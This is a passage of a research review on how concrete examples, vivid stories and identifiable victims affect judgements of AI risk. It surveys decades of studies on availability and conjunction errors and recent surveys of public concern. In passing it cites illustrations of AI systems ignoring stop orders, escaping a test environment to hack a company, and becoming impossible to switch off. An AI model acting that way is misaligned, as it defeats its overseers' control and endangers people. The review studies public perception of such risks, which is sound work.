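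These results don't refute Slovic's account, because it was built largely on hazards that already existed. People rating nuclear power in 1978 knew that reactors existed and only had to judge how dangerous they were, whereas people rating an AI that kills everyone may doubt that it will ever exist, and may feel little dread of something they regard as fiction. That would fit Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey of American voters, who considered the existential scenarios both the most damaging and the least likely.

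People may also dread loss of control but not say so when a pollster asks about "risk". To find out, researchers would have to measure dread directly. The Basel Risk Norms, a dataset described in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, contain ratings of 1,004 sources of risk on nine scales, including one from "calm" to "dread" and one from "not fatal" to "fatal". Artificial intelligence is on the list, but a rating of AI in general can't separate fear of losing control of it from fear of unemployment. Researchers could ask people to rate loss of control and unemployment separately on the same scales, and then ask how likely each one is.

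## How a concrete example changes a judgement of risk

Hearing what losing control of AI could look like may change how a person judges the risk. She may have learned something, or the danger may come to mind more easily. Since the 1970s psychologists have tried to separate these effects, mostly with questions about words, diseases and natural disasters. Their experiments show that naming a case or adding a cause often raises the probability people give an event, sometimes even when the added detail can't logically make it more probable. The evidence that vivid language or a single victim changes people's judgements is weaker.

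### Four ways to describe one risk

"Concrete", "detailed", "vivid" and "personal" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. The table gives four invented ways to fill in the general statement that an AI system could act outside human control and kill people.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Concrete example | "For example, an AI system that runs a power grid could ignore an order to stop and cut off a hospital's electricity." |
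| Extra detail | "In a January cold spell, a week after a software update, an AI system that runs Ohio's power grid could ignore an order to stop and cut off the electricity to a hospital in Toledo." |
| Vividness | "The ward goes black and the ventilators fall silent. Nurses kneel by the beds and squeeze air into their patients' lungs by hand." |
| Identifiable victim | "Dorothy Hale, a retired bus driver of 71, was on a ventilator when an AI system cut off the hospital's electricity. She died before her daughter got there." |

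The reader learns from the concrete example what kind of event the general statement covers, including how it could kill someone. She learns little more about the danger from the extra details, such as the month or the city. They add conditions that must all hold for the described event to happen, but they don't change how bad it would be.

Vividness is how easily a text calls up an image or a feeling. A text can be concrete without being vivid. For example, "AI-controlled grid disconnects hospital, 14 dead" describes a particular case in flat, official language. An identifiable victim is one particular person shown as harmed, rather than a number of people. Dorothy's story may make readers care more but give them less information about the scale of the risk, because it mentions only one death.

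Real warnings usually mix all four. A researcher who found that Dorothy's story raised more concern than the general statement couldn't tell whether the hospital, the details, the tone or Dorothy herself caused the increase. To find out, the researcher would have to change one of them at a time.

### Why a detailed story can't be more probable

Imagine 1,000 equally likely versions of the next 20 years, and suppose that in 20 of them an AI system cuts off a hospital's electricity. In some of those 20 the hospital is in Toledo. However many there are, there can't be more than 20, because every future with a blackout in a Toledo hospital is also a future with a blackout in a hospital. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the conjunction rule, and consider it perhaps the simplest law of probability:

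P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Here B is the general outcome and A is anything the story adds to it. The two sides are equal only if A is certain to be true whenever B is true.

A scenario becomes much less likely as steps are added. If it has four steps and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, chance of happening. A fifth step with a 70% chance lowers this to about 17%. But the scenario may seem more likely to a listener with each added step, because each one helps to explain the others.

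The list "an AI system causes deaths through a power grid, a water supply or in some other way" describes the same event as the general statement "an AI system causes deaths", so it has the same probability. A story that adds details with "and" describes a narrower event, so it cannot be more probable than the general statement. In experiments, however, people often judge both the list and the story to be more probable than the general statement.

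### Availability

A concrete example can change a judgement of risk partly because people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of cases. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this mental shortcut the availability heuristic. It usually works, since common things are easier to remember than rare ones, but it gives the wrong answer when something else makes a case easy to remember.

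Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, asked 152 people whether each of five letters, K, L, N, R and V, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of the letters, and the typical estimate was that first place was twice as common. Words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place. In another version, paying people for accurate answers made no difference.

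In a second experiment, people listened to a recorded list of 39 names. On some lists 19 were very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 were less famous men; on others the sexes were reversed. When asked whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 of 99 listeners wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners, asked to write down the names they remembered, listed an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

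The same thing seems to happen with real dangers. The essay *Availability*, named after the 1973 paper, describes a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues in which people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease actually killed about 16 times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, though suicide was twice as common. An obvious explanation is that people hear more about murders than suicides, but the estimates alone can't prove it.

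Nobody can recall a loss of control over AI that killed thousands of people. For events that seem unique, Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people try to construct a story leading from the present to the event. People judge the event probable if they can think of a compelling story, and impossible or very unlikely if they can't think of a reasonable one. Tversky and Kahneman expect many readers to have noticed that an accidental nuclear war seemed more likely for a while after they saw a film about one. They didn't test this, and all ten experiments in their paper used questions with a countable answer.

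Availability can also make people underestimate a risk. The paper cites a 1962 study of people living on flood plains, who seemed to treat the largest flood they had recently experienced as the worst they needed to worry about. One person might give loss of control a 1% chance because she can't imagine how it would happen, while another gives it 50% after seeing a film. Both are using the same shortcut, without much evidence.

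A compelling story can also make it harder to imagine others. Tversky and Kahneman note that once people have interpreted an uncertain situation one way, they find it hard to see it another way. A reader who has pictured the hospital blackout may judge the risk of "loss of control" by how likely power cuts are, and forget that people can also give up control to AI.

### Unpacking a category into named cases

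Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a theory of what happens when someone lists the cases inside a general category. According to *Support Theory* (1994), people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. They called the listing of cases "unpacking". Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, give the theory's formula:

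judged probability of H rather than A = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Suppose that someone judges how likely an outcome is by comparing its support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, with the support for the alternative. If loss of control of AI has a support of 10 for her and continued human control has 90, she gives loss of control a 10% chance. Then she reads a list of ways in which people could lose control, and the support for loss of control rises to 15. Her estimate becomes 15 / (15 + 90), or about 14%. If she also reads a list of ways in which people could keep control, and the support for continued control rises from 90 to 135, her estimate returns to 10%. So a one-sided list of examples can change her estimate even if it contains nothing she didn't know.

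Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford University. They described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis (an inflammation of the stomach and gut), an ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had the same list plus three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. "None of the above" on the short list covers the same possibilities as the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" on the long list, so the totals should have matched. They were 50% on the short list and 69% on the long one. Doctors with the long list also gave gastroenteritis a lower probability, 16% instead of 31%.

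Some of these doctors may have forgotten about appendicitis until they saw the word. In that case the longer list helped them. But another of the experiments leaves little room for forgetting. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv the case of a 67-year-old man with a heart attack, and each physician judged one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
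| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

One of the four outcomes must happen, so the estimates should total 100%. Physicians already know that a patient may live for another five years, so naming an outcome seems only to have made it more prominent, and therefore more probable in their judgement. When the researchers offered medical students only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the average estimates were 78% and 21%, which total almost 100%. The estimates add up to too much when the alternative to the named outcome is a group of unnamed ones.

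Unpacking also affected people's decisions. In one study, 148 medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. Of those whose text named only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% of those whose text also named four others that were more serious. Both texts said that many diagnoses were possible.

### When an example lowers the estimate

Other researchers have found that an example can have the opposite effect. Hadjichristidis and colleagues gave 162 British and American students a set of short descriptions, such as one of Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely it was that Sarah hated some types of pets. Others judged the same event worded as hating "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and a third group judged it worded as hating "horses or some other types of pets".

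The average estimate across the descriptions was 56.2% for the general question. Naming a typical case, like the tarantulas, made almost no difference (57.3%), but naming an atypical one, like the horses, lowered the estimate to 44.6%. Under support theory, unpacking should never lower it. The experiment had only seven usable descriptions, so the size of the drop might be different with other examples, but Hadjichristidis had found a similar drop before, when people gave death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" a lower probability than death from a natural cause.

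Hadjichristidis and colleagues think people judge a category by its typical members. When the question names an atypical one, people include it and may average the cases when they should add them up. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, likewise found that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two alone, which looks like averaging.

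Some students in the Sarah experiment studied a word list containing "tarantulas" or "horses" for a minute before they answered the general question. The list had no effect, so bringing a case to mind wasn't enough to change the judgement, and the question itself had to mention the case. This result is a problem for any simple version of the availability heuristic.

Which example someone uses to explain the risks of AI may therefore matter more than whether they use one at all. An example that seems typical to the listener might raise her estimate of the risk or leave it unchanged, while a far-fetched one could make the whole category seem less likely. The studies of AI risks in a later section are better evidence than a question about tarantulas on whether far-fetched examples have this effect.

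### The earthquake and the flood

In April 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students in British Columbia about events that might happen the next year. Half of them judged the probability of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half judged the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause a flood in which more than 1,000 people drowned. The first group gave the flood 2.2% on average and the second gave the earthquake and flood 3.1%. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

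By the conjunction rule, a California flood caused by an earthquake can't be more probable than a flood somewhere in North America, since any California flood is also a North American flood. Judging the California flood more probable is the conjunction error. The earthquake makes the flood easier to believe in by supplying a cause.

Professional forecasters made the same error. At a congress in Istanbul in July 1982, 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, each estimated the chance of one of two events happening the next year. Those asked about a suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union gave an average of 0.14%. Those asked about the same suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland gave an average of 0.47%, more than three times as high, although that event is narrower.

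A cause raises the estimate most when it is plausible but doesn't come to mind by itself. People put the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the probability of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. The effect was smaller than in the Polish question, and Tversky and Kahneman suspect this is because people who read about a fall in consumption think of high prices anyway. If so, an AI scenario should have the greatest effect on people who have never thought about how an AI system could escape control.

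Each student and forecaster saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. The comparison shows that the two groups' answers are inconsistent, but not which answer is wrong. Perhaps 3.1% was too high, or perhaps the students who gave the flood 2.2% hadn't thought of earthquakes and should have given it more. Similarly, if people give a detailed AI disaster a higher probability than AI disasters in general, the example may have misled them, or the general question may not have brought enough possible disasters to mind.

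The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (1991) argues that most of the supposed errors in this research don't violate probability theory. People may also be answering a slightly different question, such as how informative a statement is, or how likely the flood would be if the earthquake happened.

To test whether people had merely misunderstood the word "probable", Tversky and Kahneman offered them a bet that didn't use it. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and promised $25 to anyone whose chosen sequence of colours came up on successive rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which made it harder to get. Of the people playing for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, presumably because it had more green.

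The wording of a question strongly affects people's estimates. When students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group a higher figure, even though it is part of the first. When the question instead asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% made this error. The share fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55. Pollsters could use this method by asking in how many of 100 possible futures people lose control of AI, and in how many of those anyone dies.

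### Insurance against terrorism

The same error can affect how much people will pay. In a 1993 study, Eric Johnson, John Hershey and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for life insurance on a flight. Those who considered a policy covering death from terrorism offered about $14 on average, while others offered about $12 for a policy covering death for any reason, including terrorism.

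"Terrorism", like "earthquake", names a cause that people can picture, but it also names something they dread. The price people will pay, like their rating of concern, depends on both how likely they think an event is and how they feel about it. The two dollars may therefore reflect fear as much as a higher estimate of the chance of dying. If a description of an AI attack made people willing to pay more for AI safety, that alone wouldn't show that they thought an attack was more likely.

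### Vivid language and single victims

Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson, two psychologists, reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and found little support for the idea that the most vivid description has the largest effect. In most of the experiments, vivid wording and pictures changed people's judgements no more than dull presentations of the same information did. Case histories had more effect than statistics, but the two differ in more than vividness, and people often pay little attention to statistics anyway. Taylor and Thompson thought that vividness might matter mainly when vivid and dull information compete for attention, as they do in a newspaper but seldom in a laboratory.

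Later comparisons of stories and statistics have had mixed results. In 1997 Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss pooled earlier experiments and found that statistics were slightly more persuasive. A 2015 analysis of pooled studies by Simon Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on intentions. Traci Freling and colleagues pooled 61 studies in 2020 and also found statistics more persuasive overall, but stories were more persuasive when the subject involved a severe threat, health or the reader personally.

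Loss of control might be one of those exceptions, because experts describe it as a severe threat. But a reader who thinks of it as science fiction may not feel threatened, and there are no death tolls from past disasters to compare with a story.

The best-known experiment on an identifiable victim was about charity. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 2007 that people who had just earned $5 gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and $1.14 after reading statistics about hunger in Africa. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled 41 studies of the effect in 2016 and found an average correlation of about 0.05, which accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in responses. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the 2007 experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect.

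Even if Rokia's story did raise donations, that wouldn't show that a story like Dorothy's makes people think a danger is more likely, because donors to a hunger charity already know that the hunger exists. People did judge probabilities in the experiments on unpacking and conjunctions, but those experiments changed what the question said could happen, often in a short, dry phrase such as "an earthquake in California".

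### When an example informs and when it distorts

An example informs people if it corrects a misunderstanding of how bad a risk would be, but it distorts their judgement if it makes the risk seem more likely without giving evidence that it is. Researchers have to ask about severity and likelihood separately to tell which has happened.

Ben, from the previous section, thought that people would probably lose control of AI, but he pictured a program misbehaving for an afternoon. Suppose he reads the hospital example and raises his rating of how bad a loss of control could be from 2 to 8 out of 10. He has learned that "loss of control" can include much worse events than the one he pictured. The example gives him no reason to think that loss of control is more likely.

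There are harder cases, and the table sets them beside Ben's.

| What changes | Why it changes | Does the example inform or distort? |
|---|---|---|
| Severity rises | She didn't know that people could die | Informs |
| Severity rises to the maximum | She takes the worst case for the typical one | Distorts |
| Likelihood rises | She hadn't thought of this way of losing control | May inform |
| Likelihood rises | She knew of it already but can now picture it | Distorts |

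The two rows on likelihood resemble the two groups of doctors. A Stanford doctor who had overlooked appendicitis was right to raise her estimate when she saw it on the list, but the physicians in Tel Aviv gave too much weight to outcomes they already knew about. A survey would record a rise in both cases, so researchers also have to ask people whether the idea was new to them.

Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare equally specific possibilities, rather than one named diagnosis against all the unnamed others. The same advice would apply to a text about AI. If it lists three ways people could lose control, it should also list three ways they could keep control, such as monitoring a system, limiting what it can reach or not deploying it. If a reader's estimate rises after the first list and falls back after the second, the first list probably only made loss of control more prominent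 in her mind.

A news report of one real accident is evidence that such accidents happen, but not of how often, while an invented story can at most show that an outcome is possible. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but potentially very misleading as the main way of estimating a probability. A writer who uses an invented example can therefore say in the next sentence that it illustrates how bad the outcome could be, and then give whatever evidence there is about how likely it is.

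## Experiments that described AI risks more concretely

Hardly anyone has tested whether people see loss of control as a greater risk when they read an example as well as a general statement. Most experiments on messages about AI compare two concrete texts, or compare a text with no text. Most also measure how concerned readers are, which doesn't show whether they came to think the danger more likely or more severe.

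### Definitions with and without examples

The closest test comes from the October 2025 Clearer Thinking study, in which job loss ranked fourth of 16 concerns. Participants were randomly assigned to read either a one-sentence definition of each concern (200 people) or the definition plus a longer description with examples (203 people). Average concern was 0.14 points higher in the second group, on the scale from 0 to 4. Travis M. reports that this difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily produce it.

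Travis M. concludes that more detailed descriptions don't meaningfully increase concern, but the numbers are too uncertain for that. The margin of error depends on how much participants' average ratings varied. A standard deviation of 0.9 is a reasonable assumption, because the median rating was 2.63 and a quarter of participants averaged 2 or less, which is roughly what a bell curve with that spread would give. The margin is then

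1.96 × 0.9 × √(1/200 + 1/203) ≈ 0.18 points,

and the 95% interval for the effect runs from about −0.04 to 0.32. The examples may have done nothing, or they may have raised concern by almost a third of a point. That would be a modest effect, but job loss leads superintelligence by only about 0.3 to 0.6 points in the same study. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect would have had to be about 0.25 points.

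The 0.14 is also an average over 16 very different descriptions. The one for superintelligence includes a scenario where a billion AIs work together and ends with the possible "end of all life on earth", whereas the short definition mentions only potential harm to humanity. The description of ceding control is much milder. Its examples are software that picks advertisements and the next video on YouTube or TikTok, and people spending more time on their phones. The description of job loss covers the spinning jenny, Amazon's shops without checkout staff, and copywriters whose work is under threat. Some of the longer texts also give reasons to worry less. The one on biased AI mentions that humans are often biased too, and the one on AI suffering begins by saying that, as far as anyone knows, AIs are not conscious.

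Some descriptions may therefore have raised concern while others lowered it. Separate results for job loss and superintelligence would be the most useful for comparing the two risks, but Travis M. reports only the overall effect. Clearer Thinking could calculate the separate results from the answers it already has. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 and a correlation of 0.48, as assumed earlier, the margin of error for a change in the gap between the two concerns is about 0.24 points. The study could probably detect a change that closed the whole gap, but not one that closed a quarter of it.

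Travis M. offers several explanations for the small effect. Participants may have had settled views, since most claimed to know a fair amount about AI, or they may have been too worried already to become more so. The second explanation can't fully explain the result, because the median of 2.63 could still have risen by more than a point. People who knew less about AI might have reacted more strongly.

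The survey in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) used both general and concrete descriptions. Participants rated their concern about 12 named risks, such as ethical implications, and then judged ten applications, such as AI-enabled public surveillance. But the same people answered both parts, and the first asked about concern while the second asked about perceived risk and willingness to adopt the technology. A gap between the two sets of answers could therefore come from the different questions as easily as from the concrete examples.

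### One victim or many

Tabi Ward led a larger experiment for her honours thesis, with 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post by her research team, describes the design. The researchers wrote short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons, using ChatGPT for the first drafts. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one with statistics on the scope of the problem. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one story.

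Concern rose after every story, and slightly more after stories with an identifiable victim than after statistical versions (coefficient −0.06, p = .016). The coefficient is negative because the researchers coded the statistical version as the higher number. Based on the p-value, the 95% interval for the size of the difference is about 0.01 to 0.11. If the coefficient is in points on the rating scale, a difference of 0.06 is equivalent to six readers in 100 answering one point higher because of the victim and the rest answering the same.

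Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to vividness. Readers rated the individual stories as more vivid. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable, vividness accounted for −0.04 of the −0.06, and whether the risk felt controllable accounted for almost none. The remaining direct effect of −0.02 was not significant. However, the researchers randomised the victims rather than the vividness, so the analysis can't rule out that some readers called a story vivid because they were already more alarmed.

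According to a figure caption in the post, readers found the stories with identifiable victims less vivid, which contradicts this account. The caption is probably wrong, because if the statistical stories had been more vivid, the −0.04 would mean that vividness lowers concern, and Ward and colleagues conclude the opposite from it.

Both versions of every story described a particular kind of harm, so the experiment compared one concrete text with another. It didn't test whether either version raises concern more than a general statement such as "AI could be used to make chemical weapons". Concern rose after every story, but this is weaker evidence because the experiment had no control group that read nothing about AI. Some of the rise might come from answering the same questions twice.

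Three of the four topics also had little to do with loss of control, and the fourth, an AI-designed nerve agent, is a case of misuse unless the AI acted by itself. The nerve agent story with a single victim was the most compelling, although it was the only one set in a hypothetical future and not based on a news report. This is some evidence that a story about a severe danger can be compelling without being based on a real case, but it comes from only one story on one topic.

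One reader of the post doubted that the finding applies to existential risk, arguing that a story about an AI takeover has to be specific to be vivid, and that overly specific stories seem to backfire. None of the AI experiments described here tests this directly, though it would fit the word-problem experiments in which an atypical example lowered people's estimates. People may reject the whole idea of a takeover because one step of the story seems silly, and a general statement has no such steps. Another reader accepted vividness but objected to making concern the goal, because concern is a good sign only if people have understood something true. Ward's team similarly concedes in a footnote that vivid stories can go too far, as the television series *Chernobyl* may have done for nuclear power.

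### Headlines about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments on 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

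Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, on a scale from 1 to 5. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and both increases remained significant after an adjustment for that number. In June they also asked the question on a scale from 1 to 10. That increase was 0.31 points, about half as large as the other June increase relative to the length of the scale, and was no longer significant after the adjustment (p = .25).

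The capability question is hard to interpret. Respondents judged how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, and someone can think AI is capable of something without expecting AI to do it. Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first experiment that the answers might mix likelihood and impact. In the later experiments, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred.

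In June, people thought existential risks were much less likely than immediate ones, but they rated the impact of both, and of AI's benefits, about the same. The question asked how "significant" the impact would be, which measures importance more than harm, since a cure for cancer would also be very significant. Still, it is odd that an existential catastrophe didn't stand out here or in the German survey.

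The main purpose of the experiments was to find out whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. On the whole, it didn't. Its effects on immediate risks varied from one experiment to the next:

| Rating of immediate risks | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (adjusted p below .01) | +0.12 (adjusted p = .22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (adjusted p = .37) | +0.07 (adjusted p = .71) |
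| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (adjusted p = .051) | +0.11 (adjusted p = .67) |

The earlier result is from February for capability and May for the other two. The only sign of distraction is the 0.42 fall in perceived impact, which did not recur in the larger sample a month later. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, the findings are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show how such stories affect institutions, funding or regulators' attention.

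According to the picture caption in the University of Zurich's press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, people fear for their jobs more than for their survival. But the effects in the table are for immediate risks as a group, which also includes bias and misinformation, so we can't tell from them how headlines about extinction affect worry about jobs in particular.

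In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 97 Americans separate questions about losing control of AI, such as whether humans may become unable to turn advanced systems off, and about AI replacing human workers. The participants answered before and after reading excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms from AI, one of which compared AI's power with that of nuclear weapons.

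Hou and colleagues summarised the results with Bayes factors, which measure how many times better one hypothesis fits the data than another. The hypothesis that views on replacing workers stayed the same fitted the data about seven times better than the hypothesis that they changed. The data on loss of control were inconclusive. But participants came to see AI's effect on society as much less positive and lost confidence in safety testing.

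Most of the questions about work didn't measure fear, so the answers are weak evidence that warnings about catastrophe don't affect fears about jobs. Some were about whether AI will be as good as human doctors in 10 to 20 years, for example, or whether people would prefer an AI teacher. The statements about losing control also differed between the two questionnaires, which might explain a change in people's answers, or the lack of one. Hou and colleagues compared these 97 people's answers only with their own earlier ones, although four other groups in the experiment had read neutral texts.

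Hou and colleagues used those four groups to test the effect of humanlike wording. Two groups read about language models. The humanlike version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The other two groups read about recommendation systems, such as those that suggest videos on YouTube, with or without humanlike wording. The wording made little or no difference to people's views, including those on loss of control. Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its language, which is consistent with Ward's experiment, where describing a single victim added little.

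### Making a danger feel close

Giving a possible date can also make a danger more concrete. In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this for job loss with 2,440 US adults. Three groups each read that experts expect "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by one of three years (2026, 2030 or 2060). A fourth group received no timeline.

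The abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the three texts together increased concern about unemployment, but that a shorter timeline generally didn't increase it further. The texts also didn't change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a university news article, adds that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry on its own, perhaps because readers found it more credible. The same article also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the 2060 result and with the abstract. The 2060 group may still not differ from the other two, since one effect can be just above the threshold for significance and another just below it.

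If credibility is the reason, it would be a problem for any text that tries to make loss of control seem imminent, because a reader who doesn't believe the date may also discount the danger. But Menon and Zhang asked only about job loss and didn't measure how credible people found the forecasts.

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, went further by putting each reader into the story. Their two experiments were about cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and cyberattacks on satellites (894 people). Neither was about AI risk, but the method could apply to it. One group wrote a story about their own lives after such an event, with an AI system that knew some of their circumstances and suggested how to continue. A second group read a ready-made story on the topic. A third used the same writing system for an unrelated subject, such as meeting a celebrity. The first group's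 stories provide the link to the reader's own life that Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, consider missing from messages about extinction.

The personal stories made both dangers feel closer but changed people's views on policy much less reliably. The table gives the personal story's advantage over each alternative, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Topic | Against a ready-made story | Against unrelated writing |
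|---|---|---|---|
| Danger feels close | Science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Danger feels close | Satellites | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Support for policy | Science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Support for policy | Satellites | 0.54 | 0.67 |

In the funding experiment, people who wrote about the problem felt much closer to it than those who wrote about something else, but were hardly more willing to spend money on it. The two experiments also used different policy questions, which may partly explain the contrast between the topics. Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't ask how likely or how severe the dangers were. A similar experiment on loss of control might make people feel closer to the problem even if they still consider it improbable.

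### Changes that people report themselves

Noah Wilson studied the question more directly in a pilot study with 100 Americans, 80 from an online panel and 20 from his friends and family. Each read one of four short texts about catastrophic AI risk. One summarised experts' worries, another explained why an AI system may pursue its goals too literally, and a third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company. The fourth was a story in which companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until people can no longer turn the systems off.

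Afterwards, 79% of all participants said that the text had made them more concerned, including 21% who were "much more concerned". Wilson takes this as confirmation that short texts can change public perceptions. But he asked people how their views had changed instead of measuring them before and after. Someone who has just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for, particularly if the researcher is a friend. There was also no comparison group that read something unrelated, so it is impossible to estimate how many would have said the same anyway.

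The story about gradual loss of control raised concern most, with an average score of 1.88, and the text about literal goals raised it least, with 1.24. This difference is worth following up because the first text shows events in order, while the second mainly explains a mechanism. But with about 25 readers per text, differences of this size often arise by chance (p = .179). Wilson also reports an effect size of 0.228 (Cohen's *f*) as evidence that reading had a moderate impact, but this figure measures how far the four texts differed from one another, not the effect of reading any of them.

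*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports answers to the same questions before and after a Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk on why advanced AI could cause extinction, and Greg Kestin then presented counterarguments to him. Both times, 89 people estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded.

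The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

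The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their initial estimates were far above the median of 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. There was no comparison group, and the speaker co-wrote the paper. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some of the audience may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the polling was anonymous. The event consisted mostly of argument, so even a real change of mind wouldn't show the effect of a concrete example.

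Campaigners have also tested a real example. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious held "dial tests", in which people turn a dial up or down while they listen to a message, with groups of conservative and liberal men and women. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a message that starts with present problems such as jobs, then describes how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face, and only then turns to future catastrophes. Engagious found that this sequence appealed to both political sides. But these were focus groups without random assignment, and the example was one part of a longer message, so nobody can tell how much it contributed to the message's appeal.

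### What the experiments jointly support

Reading about an AI danger somewhat raises people's perception of the risk compared with reading nothing. The best evidence is from Hoes and Gilardi, who found this effect for existential risk in two samples. Menon and Zhang found it for job loss. Making the text more detailed or more personal seems to add less. The Clearer Thinking descriptions added 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and the headlines about extinction added 0.25 to 0.28. However, the two studies asked different questions, and the uncertainty range around the 0.14 includes both zero and 0.28.

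If this difference is real, a likely reason is that people learn something new from a first text, while extra details mostly elaborate on what they already understand. The results for newcomers fit this explanation. At Harvard, people who knew little about the arguments changed their views most. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment on science funding, the personal story made the danger feel closer than the ready-made one did, by 0.55 standard deviations among people unfamiliar with the topic and 0.16 among the rest.

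These experiments do not show that a concrete example would move loss of control above job loss in a ranking. An example might raise concern about both risks equally and leave their order unchanged. It might even widen the gap, because most people have seen someone lose a job and can picture that more easily than an AI that nobody can stop.

Two other experiments from 2026 also lack a separate measure of concern about loss of control. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, varied whether 635 Chinese adults read about a visible or an invisible AI risk and who the information came from, but measured fear of AI in general. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, the registration of an experiment that ran in June, lists videos as the treatment and beliefs about the labour market among the outcomes, but no outcome for loss of control.

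### Designing the missing experiment

A better experiment would cover both risks and vary the description of each one separately. Every participant would read about job loss and about loss of control, in random order, and chance would decide which of three versions of each text she saw. The versions might look like this, with each one adding a sentence to the one above:

| Version | Job loss | Loss of control |
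|---|---|---|
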